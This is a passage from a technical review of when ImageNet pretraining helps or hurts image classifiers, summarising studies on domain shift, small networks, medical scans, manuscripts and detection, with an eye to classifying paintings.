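| Method | Average, source | Average, target | DomainNet, source | DomainNet, target |
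|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 89.4 | 79.7 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 91.6 | 80.7 |

On DomainNet, ordinary fine-tuning scored 24 points lower than the probe on the target, and the two-stage method avoided this loss. Most of the benefit came from the probe, since the second stage added only one point.

The test closest to a museum's situation used ImageNet's photographs for training and ImageNet-R's paintings, cartoons and other renditions for out-of-domain testing. Fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe on photographs (81.7% against 79.7%) but much less accurate on renditions (52.4% against 70.6%), so someone who checked only the accuracy on photographs would have chosen the worse method for art.

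These results do not measure how well ImageNet weights transfer, because the network in the ImageNet-R test started from CLIP weights and the networks in the other tests started from CLIP or self-supervised weights. CLIP's training images probably included many more renditions than ImageNet does, so its features may have suited art unusually well before fine-tuning.

Whether the probe outperforms fine-tuning depends partly on the quality of the pretrained features. In a test on unfamiliar kinds of animal, the probe reached 82.2% accuracy and fine-tuning 77.8%. When Kumar and colleagues switched to weights from an earlier version of MoCo, which were 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% and the probe 66%. Fine-tuning was also more accurate when the source and target images were nearly alike.

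This could reconcile the results on PACS and Office-Home. ImageNet's features suit Office-Home's everyday objects better than PACS's paintings and sketches, so fine-tuning can damage them more on Office-Home and improve them more on PACS. The PACS networks also learned from photographs and two kinds of drawing, and the drawings probably taught them features that help with paintings. Yu and colleagues did not test the two-stage method, so it is uncertain whether that method would improve on 86.1% for PACS art.

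The direct evidence for distortion is mixed. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as expected, but the difference is small, whereas in the theory some target features do not move at all. The two-stage method moved both by about a twentieth as much, which is better evidence that it works by preserving the features. Kumar and colleagues also tried stopping fine-tuning when target accuracy was highest, which requires target labels. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

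### Removing the pretrained weights

Yu and colleagues used DomainNet and NICO++ to train a ResNet-50 without pretraining, because PACS and Office-Home are too small for that. They trained on four domains at a time and tested on the other two. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of plain training from random weights and from MoCo-v2 weights, which were learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels.

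| DomainNet test domain | From scratch | MoCo-v2 weights | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (photographs) | 42.9 | 54.8 | 11.9 |
| Painting | 37.2 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| Sketch | 40.8 | 46.6 | 5.8 |
| Infograph | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Clipart | 53.6 | 57.8 | 4.2 |
| Quickdraw | 12.8 | 12.7 | −0.1 |

Pretraining helped most with photographs and almost as much with paintings. It made no difference with quickdraw, which consists of crude line drawings from an online game. Pretraining generally helped more the more the images looked like photographs.

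The comparison is reasonably fair to the networks trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues trained them for 60,000 steps instead of 15,000 and searched a range of larger step sizes for them. Supervised weights would probably give a similar result, since they did only slightly better than MoCo-v2 weights on DomainNet's paintings when the network trained on all five other domains.

The gain from pretraining also depends on the training method, ranging from 5.4 to 12.0 points on paintings across the ten methods. It was smallest with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup raised the scratch network's accuracy on paintings from 37.2% to 41.3% but barely changed the pretrained network's. Evidently, using the source images better can provide some of the same benefit as pretraining. On quickdraw, the gain ranged from −0.8 to 2.5 points, so pretraining gave no clear benefit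 with any method.

NICO++ contains only photographs, sorted by context, such as grass, water or dim light. Pretraining raised average accuracy from 49.1% to 71.1% on the 88,866 images that Yu and colleagues used. This gain of 22.0 points is more than twice the gain on DomainNet's paintings. With Mixup, the gain was 14.5 points.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar gain in *NICO++*, the paper that introduced the dataset. They selected more than 230,000 images in 80 categories, then trained a ResNet-50 on some of each category's contexts and tested it on others. Average accuracy was 52.3% with 90 epochs of training from random weights and 76.1% with 60 epochs from ImageNet weights.

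The gain is larger on NICO++ even though, by one estimate, its training and test images differ at least as much as those in PACS and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues made this estimate by training two networks to disagree as much as possible on one group of domains and as little as possible on the other, a method closely related to the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. NICO++ scored 0.338, PACS 0.325 and DomainNet 0.302. By this measure, a change of background is as large a shift as a change from photographs to drawings.

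How closely the test images resemble the pretraining data probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageNet has photographs of objects against many backgrounds, so pretraining may already have covered the contexts held out for testing. ImageNet has very few paintings, however. The amount of training data may also contribute, because the part of NICO++ that Yu and colleagues used has less than a sixth as many images as DomainNet, which gives a network trained from scratch less to learn from.

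### Adapting to unlabelled images

Domain adaptation gives the network unlabelled target images, which might reduce the need for pretraining. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, tested this on a change from computer-rendered objects to photographs, using 130,725 labelled renderings and 46,697 unlabelled photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained one ResNet-50 on the renderings alone and another with each of five adaptation methods, then repeated this with different pretraining data.

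The table gives the percentage of photographs that the network classified correctly. DANN is the method described earlier that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. MetaShift is a collection of 2.56 million photographs.

| Pretraining data | Epochs | No adaptation | DANN | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.9 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 120,000 renderings of the ten objects | 107 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 55.2 |
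| 12.8 million renderings of the ten objects | 24 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet's photographs of the ten objects | 499 | 42.7 | 49.6 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet, ten objects' subclasses merged | 10 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | 120 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet, official weights | 120 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| MetaShift | 60 | 47.2 | 58.4 | 62.7 |

All five adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation when the network was not pretrained, but better than no adaptation when it started from the official ImageNet weights. Tang and Jia conclude that domain adaptation fails without pretraining. A plausible reason is that adaptation is meant to match features across two domains, and if those features do not yet separate cars from horses, it may match cars in one domain with horses in the other.

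The conclusion is less secure than it appears from the overall accuracies. When Tang and Jia averaged accuracy over the ten categories, so that common objects no longer counted for more, all five adaptation methods scored higher (15.2% to 17.7%) than no adaptation (14.2%). These scores are all poor, since guessing would give 10%, and each comes from a single run.

The scratch networks were also trained only briefly. Twenty epochs on the renderings come to about 2.6 million image views, while 120 epochs on ImageNet come to more than 150 million. In another experiment, Tang and Jia trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the same renderings for about 12.8 million views with strong augmentation. This network reached 33.1% on the photographs without any adaptation, nine points more than the scratch network in the table. Short training explains part of the apparent gain, though 33.1% is far below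 57.1%. It is unknown whether adaptation would have helped this better scratch network.

The leakage argument concerns ImageNet's labelled photographs of the ten objects, which the adaptation task is supposed to lack. Pretraining on those 25,686 photographs alone gave higher accuracy than pretraining for ten epochs on all of ImageNet, with the same number of training steps. Merging the ten objects' fine-grained classes, so that the network no longer had to distinguish their subtypes, lowered accuracy without adaptation by 8.5 points.

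However, pretraining on 12.8 million renderings gave results close to those of 120 epochs on ImageNet, so labelled photographs of the objects were not essential. The network saw real images only as surface textures and backgrounds in the renderings. This makes it more plausible that ImageNet could help with paintings even though it contains hardly any. But the renderings showed the same ten objects as the test, so the pretraining and test images may still need to have objects in common.

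Adaptation can fail even when the network is pretrained. On a harder set of 49 objects, Tang and Jia started every network from the official ImageNet weights, and three of the five methods were still less accurate overall than no adaptation. The best method also changed with how long the network was pretrained on ImageNet. A comparison of adaptation methods for paintings may therefore hold only for the weights that the researchers used.

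### Very small networks

Pretraining gave a gain of about zero on Quickdraw because of the images, but the gain can also disappear because of the network. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) shrank two families of efficient convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, until the smallest had about 17,000 weights, few enough to run on microcontrollers. They pretrained each version on ImageNet for 32 epochs and compared it with the same network trained from scratch on DomainNet. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen domains, in per cent.

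| Network | Backbone weights | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B-0 | 3.6 million | 29.5 | 39.4 | 10.0 |
| EfficientNet B-1 | 1.45 million | 26.6 | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| EfficientNet B-2 | 501,000 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 4.4 |
| EfficientNet B-3 | 219,000 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet B-4 | 64,000 | 11.0 | 9.3 | −1.7 |
| EfficientNet B-5 | 43,000 | 9.3 | 6.8 | −2.5 |
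| EfficientNet B-7 | 17,000 | 5.2 | 3.4 | −1.8 |
| MobileNetV3 S | 927,000 | 22.0 | 28.2 | 6.2 |
| MobileNetV3 S-2 | 227,000 | 15.6 | 19.4 | 3.8 |
| MobileNetV3 S-4 | 76,000 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| MobileNetV3 S-5 | 39,000 | 8.2 | 8.1 | −0.1 |
| MobileNetV3 S-6 | 17,000 | 4.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 |

Pretraining lowered the accuracy of the smallest EfficientNets by about two points, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. The losses are small in absolute terms but large relative to the scores. EfficientNet B-5's accuracy was more than a quarter lower with pretraining than with training from scratch.

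Training length is unlikely to explain the losses, because Muralidharan and colleagues used the same default training settings for all the networks, which would tend to favour the pretrained ones. For the same reason, the 10-point gain for EfficientNet B-0 may overstate the benefit of pretraining. The researchers give no measure of variation between runs on DomainNet, so the tiny losses for MobileNetV3 could be due to chance.

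A very small network may lack the capacity for features useful for both ImageNet and the new task. EfficientNet B-4 reached only 35.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.3% for B-0, so it had learned much less that could transfer. At about 220,000 weights, pretraining improved MobileNetV3 by 3.8 points but did not improve EfficientNet, so the number of weights doesn't fully explain the gain. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the gain was closely related to the number of channels in the last convolutional layer. If that layer is too narrow, it can pass little information to the classifier, whatever the starting weights.

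They found a similar pattern in object detection when they trained on colour images and tested on infrared ones. Pretraining clearly helped the larger networks, but it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the smallest. When only the camera's viewpoint changed, the gain was not clearly related to network size.

The DomainNet scores are averages over all six domains, so pretraining could stop helping with paintings at a different network size. That size would have to be far larger to affect most work on art, because even InceptionV1, the small network that Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned on paintings, has about thirty times as many weights as EfficientNet B-3.

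## Studies across many datasets, including medical scans

A single dataset makes it hard to tell whether the gain from pretraining depends on the number of labelled images, the network or the look of the pictures, because the dataset stays the same. Studies of many datasets vary these factors, though often several at once. Few include paintings, but they help to place paintings between ordinary photographs and images that differ more from photographs, such as X-rays.

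### Twelve sets of photographs

Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. Their subjects include food, flowers, aircraft, scenes and textures. Fine-tuning was more accurate than training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset.

On two datasets, pretraining made little difference. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car, Kornblith and colleagues' best network reached 93.3% fine-tuned and 92.7% from scratch. On 100 types of aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets have fewer than 10,000 training images, so the small gaps can't be due to plentiful data. Kornblith and colleagues suggest the labels are the reason. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only ten classes, such as sports car, so a network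 can classify them without learning much about the differences between makes and years.

The matched networks gained 8 to 11 points on WikiArt from ImageNet pretraining, although by this argument it should help little with artistic style, for which ImageNet has no labels. One possible reason is that a network needs more examples to learn a style from scratch, because two Symbolist paintings may share very few exact details, while two photographs of the same model of car share many.

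The gain also shrank as the number of labelled images grew. With 47 to 800 images in total, a linear probe did at least as well as fine-tuning, as the weighted-average theory predicts for small collections. On the aircraft images, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class.

Kornblith and colleagues measured how long a network took to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer. Fine-tuning took 26 epochs on average, while training from scratch took 444, or about 5 million image views. The network that Gonthier and colleagues trained from scratch on RASTA had up to 14 million views, so it probably had enough time to learn, although paintings may take longer to learn than photographs.

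### Better ImageNet models and practical datasets

Kornblith and colleagues are better known for finding that networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on the other datasets. The correlation was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It was still 0.55 for networks trained from scratch, so part of the relationship comes from the architecture.

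The correlation for linear probes held only when all the networks were trained on ImageNet in the same way. With weights downloaded from public collections, it was low and not statistically significant. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give each correct label slightly less than full probability. This and some other common training techniques raise ImageNet accuracy a little but make the frozen features much worse for other tasks. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing a downloaded backbone that will be kept frozen.

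All 12 datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, then fitted a line through the results of those above 70%. The last column below shows how many points (out of 100) the score on each dataset rose for every 10-point increase in ImageNet accuracy.

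| Dataset | Training images | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | 22,582 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.2 |
| Retinal photographs (APTOS) | 2,930 | 0.1 |
| Satellite images | 21,600 | 0.0 |

On most of these datasets, a better ImageNet model gave almost no improvement. Stronger augmentation alone still raised the retinal scores by about 3 points, so those scores had not reached a ceiling.

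All the models in the main experiments started from ImageNet weights, so this result does not show that pretraining was useless. On the retinal photographs, starting from ImageNet weights helped a great deal, even though a model's accuracy on ImageNet hardly mattered. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) used the same collection to compare ImageNet weights with random ones. Pretraining raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 84.5 to 88.8 and that of a small transformer from 68.4 to 89.4.

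### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

The main evidence that pretraining itself can be nearly useless comes from *Transfusion* (2019), by Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 retinal photographs and to diagnose five conditions from 223,000 chest X-rays. Doctors make these diagnoses from small local signs, such as red dots on the retina, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually has one obvious subject.

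They tested two standard networks and small ones of their own design, called CBR, with only four or five convolutional layers. Scores for the retinal photographs are AUC in per cent, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

| Network | Weights | From scratch | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6 | 96.7 |
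| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Pretraining added at most 0.3 points, and a network with a twentieth of the weights scored within a point of the best. On the X-rays, pretraining changed ResNet-50's score by −1.1 to +0.6 points, depending on the condition, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

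ResNet-50 gained more from pretraining when it had fewer retinal photographs to train on. The gain was 2.4 points with 5,000 images, 1.5 with 10,000, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000. With 5,000 images, CBR-LargeT gained only 0.3 points, but it scored 93.6 without pretraining, compared with 92.2 for ResNet-50. Pretraining was therefore partly making up for ResNet-50 being too large for the data. The same may have happened on WikiArt, where depth helped only the pretrained networks.

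The conclusion depended on which networks were tested. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) tested 16 convolutional networks on the same collection of chest X-rays. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 again gained nothing from pretraining, but 12 of the other 14 networks improved, and the average gain across all 16 was about 1.5 points of AUC. Smaller networks tended to gain more. MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million weights, gained 4.0 points, though it is still about ten times the size at which the gain began to disappear in the study of very small networks.

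However, Ke and colleagues trained every network, pretrained or not, for only three epochs. Some of the networks trained from scratch had probably not finished learning, so part of the 1.5-point gain from pretraining may reflect faster learning rather than better final performance.

### Size, distance and architecture

Matsoukas and colleagues argue that Raghu and colleagues had found a special case, in which the dataset is large and unlike ImageNet. They compared five medical datasets, running each experiment five times. The table gives the gain for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a small transformer, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from ImageNet. "Scale only" refers to a test explained below.

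| Dataset | Images | Distance | ResNet-50 gain | ResNet-50, scale only | DeiT-S gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 21.0 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Skin photographs | 25,333 | 141 | 13.1 | −2.9 | 24.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 5.2 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The two datasets on which ResNet-50 gained least from pretraining are the largest and also the least similar to ImageNet, so either size or distance could explain the small gains. ResNet-50 gained most on the skin photographs, even though there are more of them than of the retinal photographs or mammograms, which suggests that similarity to ImageNet matters apart from dataset size. But the datasets use different metrics, and a point of recall on skin photographs is not equivalent to a point of AUC on mammograms.

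Paintings seem to be closer to ImageNet than any of these images. Yu and colleagues measured an FID from ImageNet of 128 for the paintings in PACS and 62 for the art in Office-Home. FID values from different teams are only roughly comparable, but a large painting collection may well gain more from pretraining than an equally large set of X-rays.

The transformer gained more from pretraining than ResNet-50 did on every dataset. Convolutional networks have useful assumptions built in, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. A transformer like DeiT-S has to learn most of these from data, and even 200,000 X-rays were apparently too few. The controlled art experiments used convolutional networks, so they may understate how much pretraining helps a transformer trained on paintings.

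More recent results on retinal images show larger gains from pretraining. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on four tasks and found that pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 to 18.4 points. The gain was at least 9 points even on two tasks with more than 100,000 images, which does not fit the idea that the gain shrinks as datasets grow.

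These averages probably overstate the effect. The pretrained group included models with no counterpart among those trained from scratch, each network had a single run, and there was almost no augmentation, which tends to hurt networks trained from scratch most. The gain also varied between matched pairs. For grading retinal swelling, pretraining raised the accuracy of the transformer SwinV2-tiny from 79.0% to 99.2%, but that of the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-tiny by only 4.2 points.

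### Keeping only the scale of the weights

Pretrained weights could help simply because they have a suitable scale. If the starting weights are too large or too small, signals can grow or fade as they pass through the layers, which slows training. Raghu and colleagues tested this by calculating the mean and variance of each layer's pretrained weights, then drawing new random weights with the same mean and variance, which keeps the scale but removes every learned feature.

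On 10,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 scored 93.3 from an ordinary random start, 94.4 with only the scale of the ImageNet weights, and 94.8 with the weights themselves. Scale alone provided about three quarters of the gain and also made training faster.

The "scale only" column in the table above shows results from the same test, run by Matsoukas and colleagues. For lymph node tissue, scale accounted for nearly all of a small gain. For skin photographs, scale alone lowered the score, so the 13.1-point gain from pretraining must have come from the particular weights. Scale seems to explain gains mainly when they are small. Gains on paintings are larger, and the contribution of the frozen low layers on RASTA would be hard to explain without useful features.

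### Pretraining on medical images instead

If visual distance reduces the benefit of ImageNet pretraining, scans might be better pretraining data for other scans. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports that medical images did better than ImageNet only when they closely matched the final task. Pretraining on ImageNet and then medical images tended to work better than using medical images alone, much as adding RASTA to ImageNet worked better than RASTA alone for paintings. Isztl and colleagues found that RETFound, a model with 303 million weights pretrained on retinal images, had a clear advantage in only one of their four tasks.

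Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, report a stronger result for generating scans. They used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. For brain scans, a model pretrained on ImageNet reached an FID of 31.7 (lower means closer to real scans), while one pretrained on about 530,000 radiology images reached 36.7. Pretraining on ImageNet and then on the radiology images gave 31.1, but the difference from ImageNet alone is within the variation between runs.

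ImageNet has more than twice as many images as the radiology collection, and they are far more varied, so this result does not establish that photographs are better for pretraining than an equal number of radiology images. The scale of the ImageNet weights could not explain the benefit of pretraining. When Georgiou and colleagues kept only the mean and variance of those weights, a larger model did much worse than from an ordinary random start (62.6 against 41.3).

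Their results may not carry over to classification. They trained linear probes on the models' internal features to identify 19 kinds of disease, and the probes did about equally well whether the smallest model had started from ImageNet or random weights. The ImageNet weights did improve the spatial organisation of these features, which closely tracked the quality of the generated scans. The scans also became slightly more useful for training a separate disease classifier, raising its F1 score from 0.43 to 0.47. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

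### Historical documents

Old manuscripts are more like paintings, because scholars also classify them by style and date. In *A Comprehensive Study of ImageNet Pre-Training for Historical Document Image Analysis* (2019), Studer, Alberti and colleagues trained four networks both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. With 3,540 annotated pages, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points when classifying pages into 12 styles of medieval script and by 11.4 points when classifying them into 15 periods.

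Pretraining helped even though ImageNet has no labels for scripts and contains nothing much like a page of parchment. However, the networks trained for only 50 epochs, whereas networks trained from scratch in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments needed 444 on average. Longer training might have narrowed the difference.

Pretraining improved accuracy by between −0.1 and 1.4 points on a task of recognising ten handwritten Japanese characters, with 70,000 training images. All the networks were already above 97%, so there was little room for improvement.

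Pretraining had mixed results when the networks had to label every pixel of a page as text, decoration, comment or background. It lowered SegNet's score by 14.0 points on one manuscript and 19.7 on another but raised it by 2.3 on a third. Studer and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be unnecessary here because each pixel counts as a training example. That cannot be the whole explanation, because pretraining raised another network's score, DeepLabV3's, by 1.2 points on the manuscript where SegNet lost 19.7. Only part of each network had pretrained weights, and in SegNet these may have worked badly with the randomly initialized ones.

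### Longer training, more labels and stronger augmentation

Object detection provides the clearest evidence that the gain from pretraining can fall to zero or below. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same detector for different lengths of time on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, which in detection also depends on how well the predicted boxes fit the objects.

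| Training steps | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 0.2 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

The gain from pretraining was still present at 180,000 steps, enough for the pretrained detector to get close to its best score, but it disappeared with longer training.

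With 10,000 photographs, the detector trained from scratch still caught up with the pretrained one, scoring 25.9 against 26.0. It did not catch up with 3,500 photographs (9.3 against 16.0) or with 1,000 (3.5 against 9.9). Kaiming He and colleagues had chosen the settings to suit the pretrained detector, but a separate search for settings that suited the scratch detector raised its score with 1,000 photographs only to 5.4.

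In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues also varied augmentation, and they trained each detector until more training stopped helping. On all of COCO, ImageNet weights raised scores by 0.3 points with simple flips and crops but lowered them by 1.0 point with the strongest augmentation. With that augmentation, the weights raised scores by 2.6 points when the detectors were trained on a fifth of the labelled photographs, but lowered them by 0.8 points when they were trained on half.

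Zoph and colleagues also trained a detector on COCO, used it to draw boxes on ImageNet's photographs, and trained a new detector on both collections. This raised the score by 1.3 points, whereas starting from ImageNet weights had lowered it by 1.0. Self-supervised weights lowered the score too, so ImageNet's labels were not the only cause of the drop.

These results are for detection, not classification. A detector has to locate objects, and ImageNet's labels only name them. COCO photographs also contain about seven labelled objects each, so 10,000 photographs provide about 70,000 examples. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 photographs with about 2.3 objects each, He and colleagues' scratch detector scored well below the pretrained one (77.6 against 82.7) despite training for eight times as many steps. The number of COCO photographs at which scratch training catches up is therefore a poor guide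 to how many paintings a museum would need. The effect of training length and augmentation is more likely to apply to paintings, and several of the scratch networks in the art studies were trained briefly and with little augmentation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar horses

Even when a network trained from scratch matches a pretrained one on the usual test images, it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019), in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, trained networks to locate 22 body parts, such as the nose and knees, in video frames of horses. They trained the networks on ten horses, then tested them on other frames of those horses and on about 20 new horses.

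With about 1,470 training frames and six times as many training steps, networks trained from scratch came close to pretrained ones on horses seen in training. They remained worse on new horses, where pretraining roughly halved the error of the stronger networks. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Mathis and colleagues chose the training schedules to give the best results on new horses. The exception was the small MobileNetV2 networks, which generalised no worse when trained from scratch. With only about 160 frames, the larger networks trained from scratch did worse than pretrained ones even on familiar horses.

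Most of the art experiments allowed a painter's work to appear in both the training and test sets, so they may have underestimated how much pretraining helps with artists new to the network. A painter in both sets is comparable to a horse the network saw in training. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet has many photographs of animals and few of paintings, but it gives a reason to expect a larger gain when no artist appears in both sets.

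### Factors that change the pretraining gain

None of these studies varied all the factors below on the same images, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. No row gives a threshold applicable to a collection of paintings.

| Factor | Usual effect on the gain | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of target data | Smaller with more labelled images | ResNet-50 on retinal photographs: 2.4 points with 5,000 images, 0.1 with 100,000 (Raghu and colleagues) | At least 9 points with over 100,000 retinal images, but almost no augmentation (Isztl and colleagues) |
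| Model size | No consistent direction | With 5,000 images, 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.3 for a network a third of its size (Raghu and colleagues) | On X-rays, smaller networks gained more (Ke and colleagues); architecture may matter more than size |
| Visual distance from ImageNet | Smaller for more distant images | ResNet-50: 13.1 points on skin photographs, 0.4 on chest X-rays (Matsoukas and colleagues) | The most distant datasets were also the largest |
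| Label distance from ImageNet | Smaller when ImageNet's labels ignore the differences that matter | 0.6 points on models of car, 0.2 on types of aircraft (Kornblith and colleagues) | 8.1 points on styles of script, which ImageNet's labels also ignore (Studer and colleagues) |
| Training length | Smaller with longer training | Detection: from 3.5 points to −0.2 (He and colleagues) | Longer training did not close the gap on unfamiliar horses (Mathis and colleagues) |

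## Experiments that alter the pretraining images

Comparisons across datasets show where ImageNet weights help, but they all use the same pretraining images. To find out which images cause the help or the harm, researchers have to change the pretraining data, train a new network and test it on the same target. Geirhos and colleagues did this by repainting ImageNet's photographs. Other teams have used smaller versions of ImageNet, removed chosen classes, pretrained on the target images instead, or filtered art out of web collections.

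### Fewer images and broader labels

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) pretrained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned each network on other photographs. The table gives average precision for detecting 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC and percentage accuracy for classifying 397 kinds of scene. The version with 127 classes keeps every image but merges related labels.

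| Pretraining data | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| All images, 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 250 classes, 1,000 images each | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| 1,000 classes, 250 images each | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| 125 classes, 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| 1,000 classes, 125 images each | 49.8 | 42.3 |
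| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Pretraining on half of ImageNet lowered scores by at most 2.5 points, and pretraining on a tenth of the images gave 40% to 55% of the gain from the full dataset. These percentages are approximate because the scores without pretraining come from other papers.

Merging the labels lowered performance by 2.8 and 3.5 points, so telling 120 breeds of dog apart contributes fairly little to the features. Tang and Jia found a larger loss from merging classes, which may be because their pretraining was short and they lacked labelled target images to repair the features.

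It is unclear whether more classes or more images per class is better. The largest difference in the table is between 54.8 and 52.5, but elsewhere in the paper Huh and colleagues give 54.6 for what appears to be the same network as the 52.5. Kornblith and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet subsets have reached conflicting conclusions about which is better.

Much of ImageNet was again dispensable in a later experiment with transformers. For *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pretrained on labelled subsets of ImageNet for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned on photographs of 1,010 species. Accuracy was 75.8% with all of ImageNet, 75.0% with a tenth of it and 71.6% with a hundredth.

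The pretraining images don't have to show the target objects. Huh and colleagues removed the 229 ImageNet classes that overlap with PASCAL's objects, and the detection score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8. This makes it more plausible that ImageNet pretraining could help with painted subjects that have no ImageNet category. However, Huh and colleagues suspect that their target tasks were too similar to ImageNet to be a demanding test, and performance on paintings might depend more on the size and variety of the pretraining data.

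### Classes that lower accuracy

Adding pretraining data can also reduce accuracy. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate things and 478 classes of mostly living ones. They trained one network on each group and a third on all the classes, then retrained only the last layer of the third network for each group. On both groups, the third network was less accurate than the network trained on that group alone. When they instead split the classes at random, so that similar classes fell in both groups, the extra data helped.

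Retraining all the layers for 420,000 steps removed the harm for inanimate things but not for living ones. AlexNet may have had too little capacity to learn good features for both, much as the smallest networks on DomainNet gained nothing from pretraining.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, estimated the effect of each ImageNet class separately. Leaving out one class at a time would reveal little, because a network that never sees poodles can learn much the same features from the other dogs. They therefore left out many classes at once:

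1. Choose 500 of the 1,000 classes at random and train a ResNet-18 on them for 16 epochs.
2. Freeze the backbone, train a new final layer on the target task, and record the probability that the network gives to the correct label of each target image.
3. Repeat this with new random choices, for 7,540 networks in all.
4. For each class, compare the networks that had it with those that did not.

If *S* is the set of classes used for pretraining and *f*(*t*; *S*) is the probability of the correct label for target image *t*, the influence of class *C* is

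Infl(*C* → *t*) = E[*f*(*t*; *S*) | *C* in *S*] − E[*f*(*t*; *S*) | *C* not in *S*]

where E denotes an average over the random choices. Suppose the networks that had seen tree frogs gave the correct label of a frog picture an average probability of 0.70, and the others 0.66. The influence of that class on that picture would be 0.04. A negative value means that the class does harm. Every network contributes to the estimate for every class, since each class is either in its half or not.

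Jain and colleagues then averaged the influences over all target images, removed the most harmful classes from ImageNet and pretrained again, which tests the influence estimates directly. The table gives accuracy with frozen features, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the results of pretraining on only the ImageNet classes that WordNet links to the target's labels.

| Target | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes |
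|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
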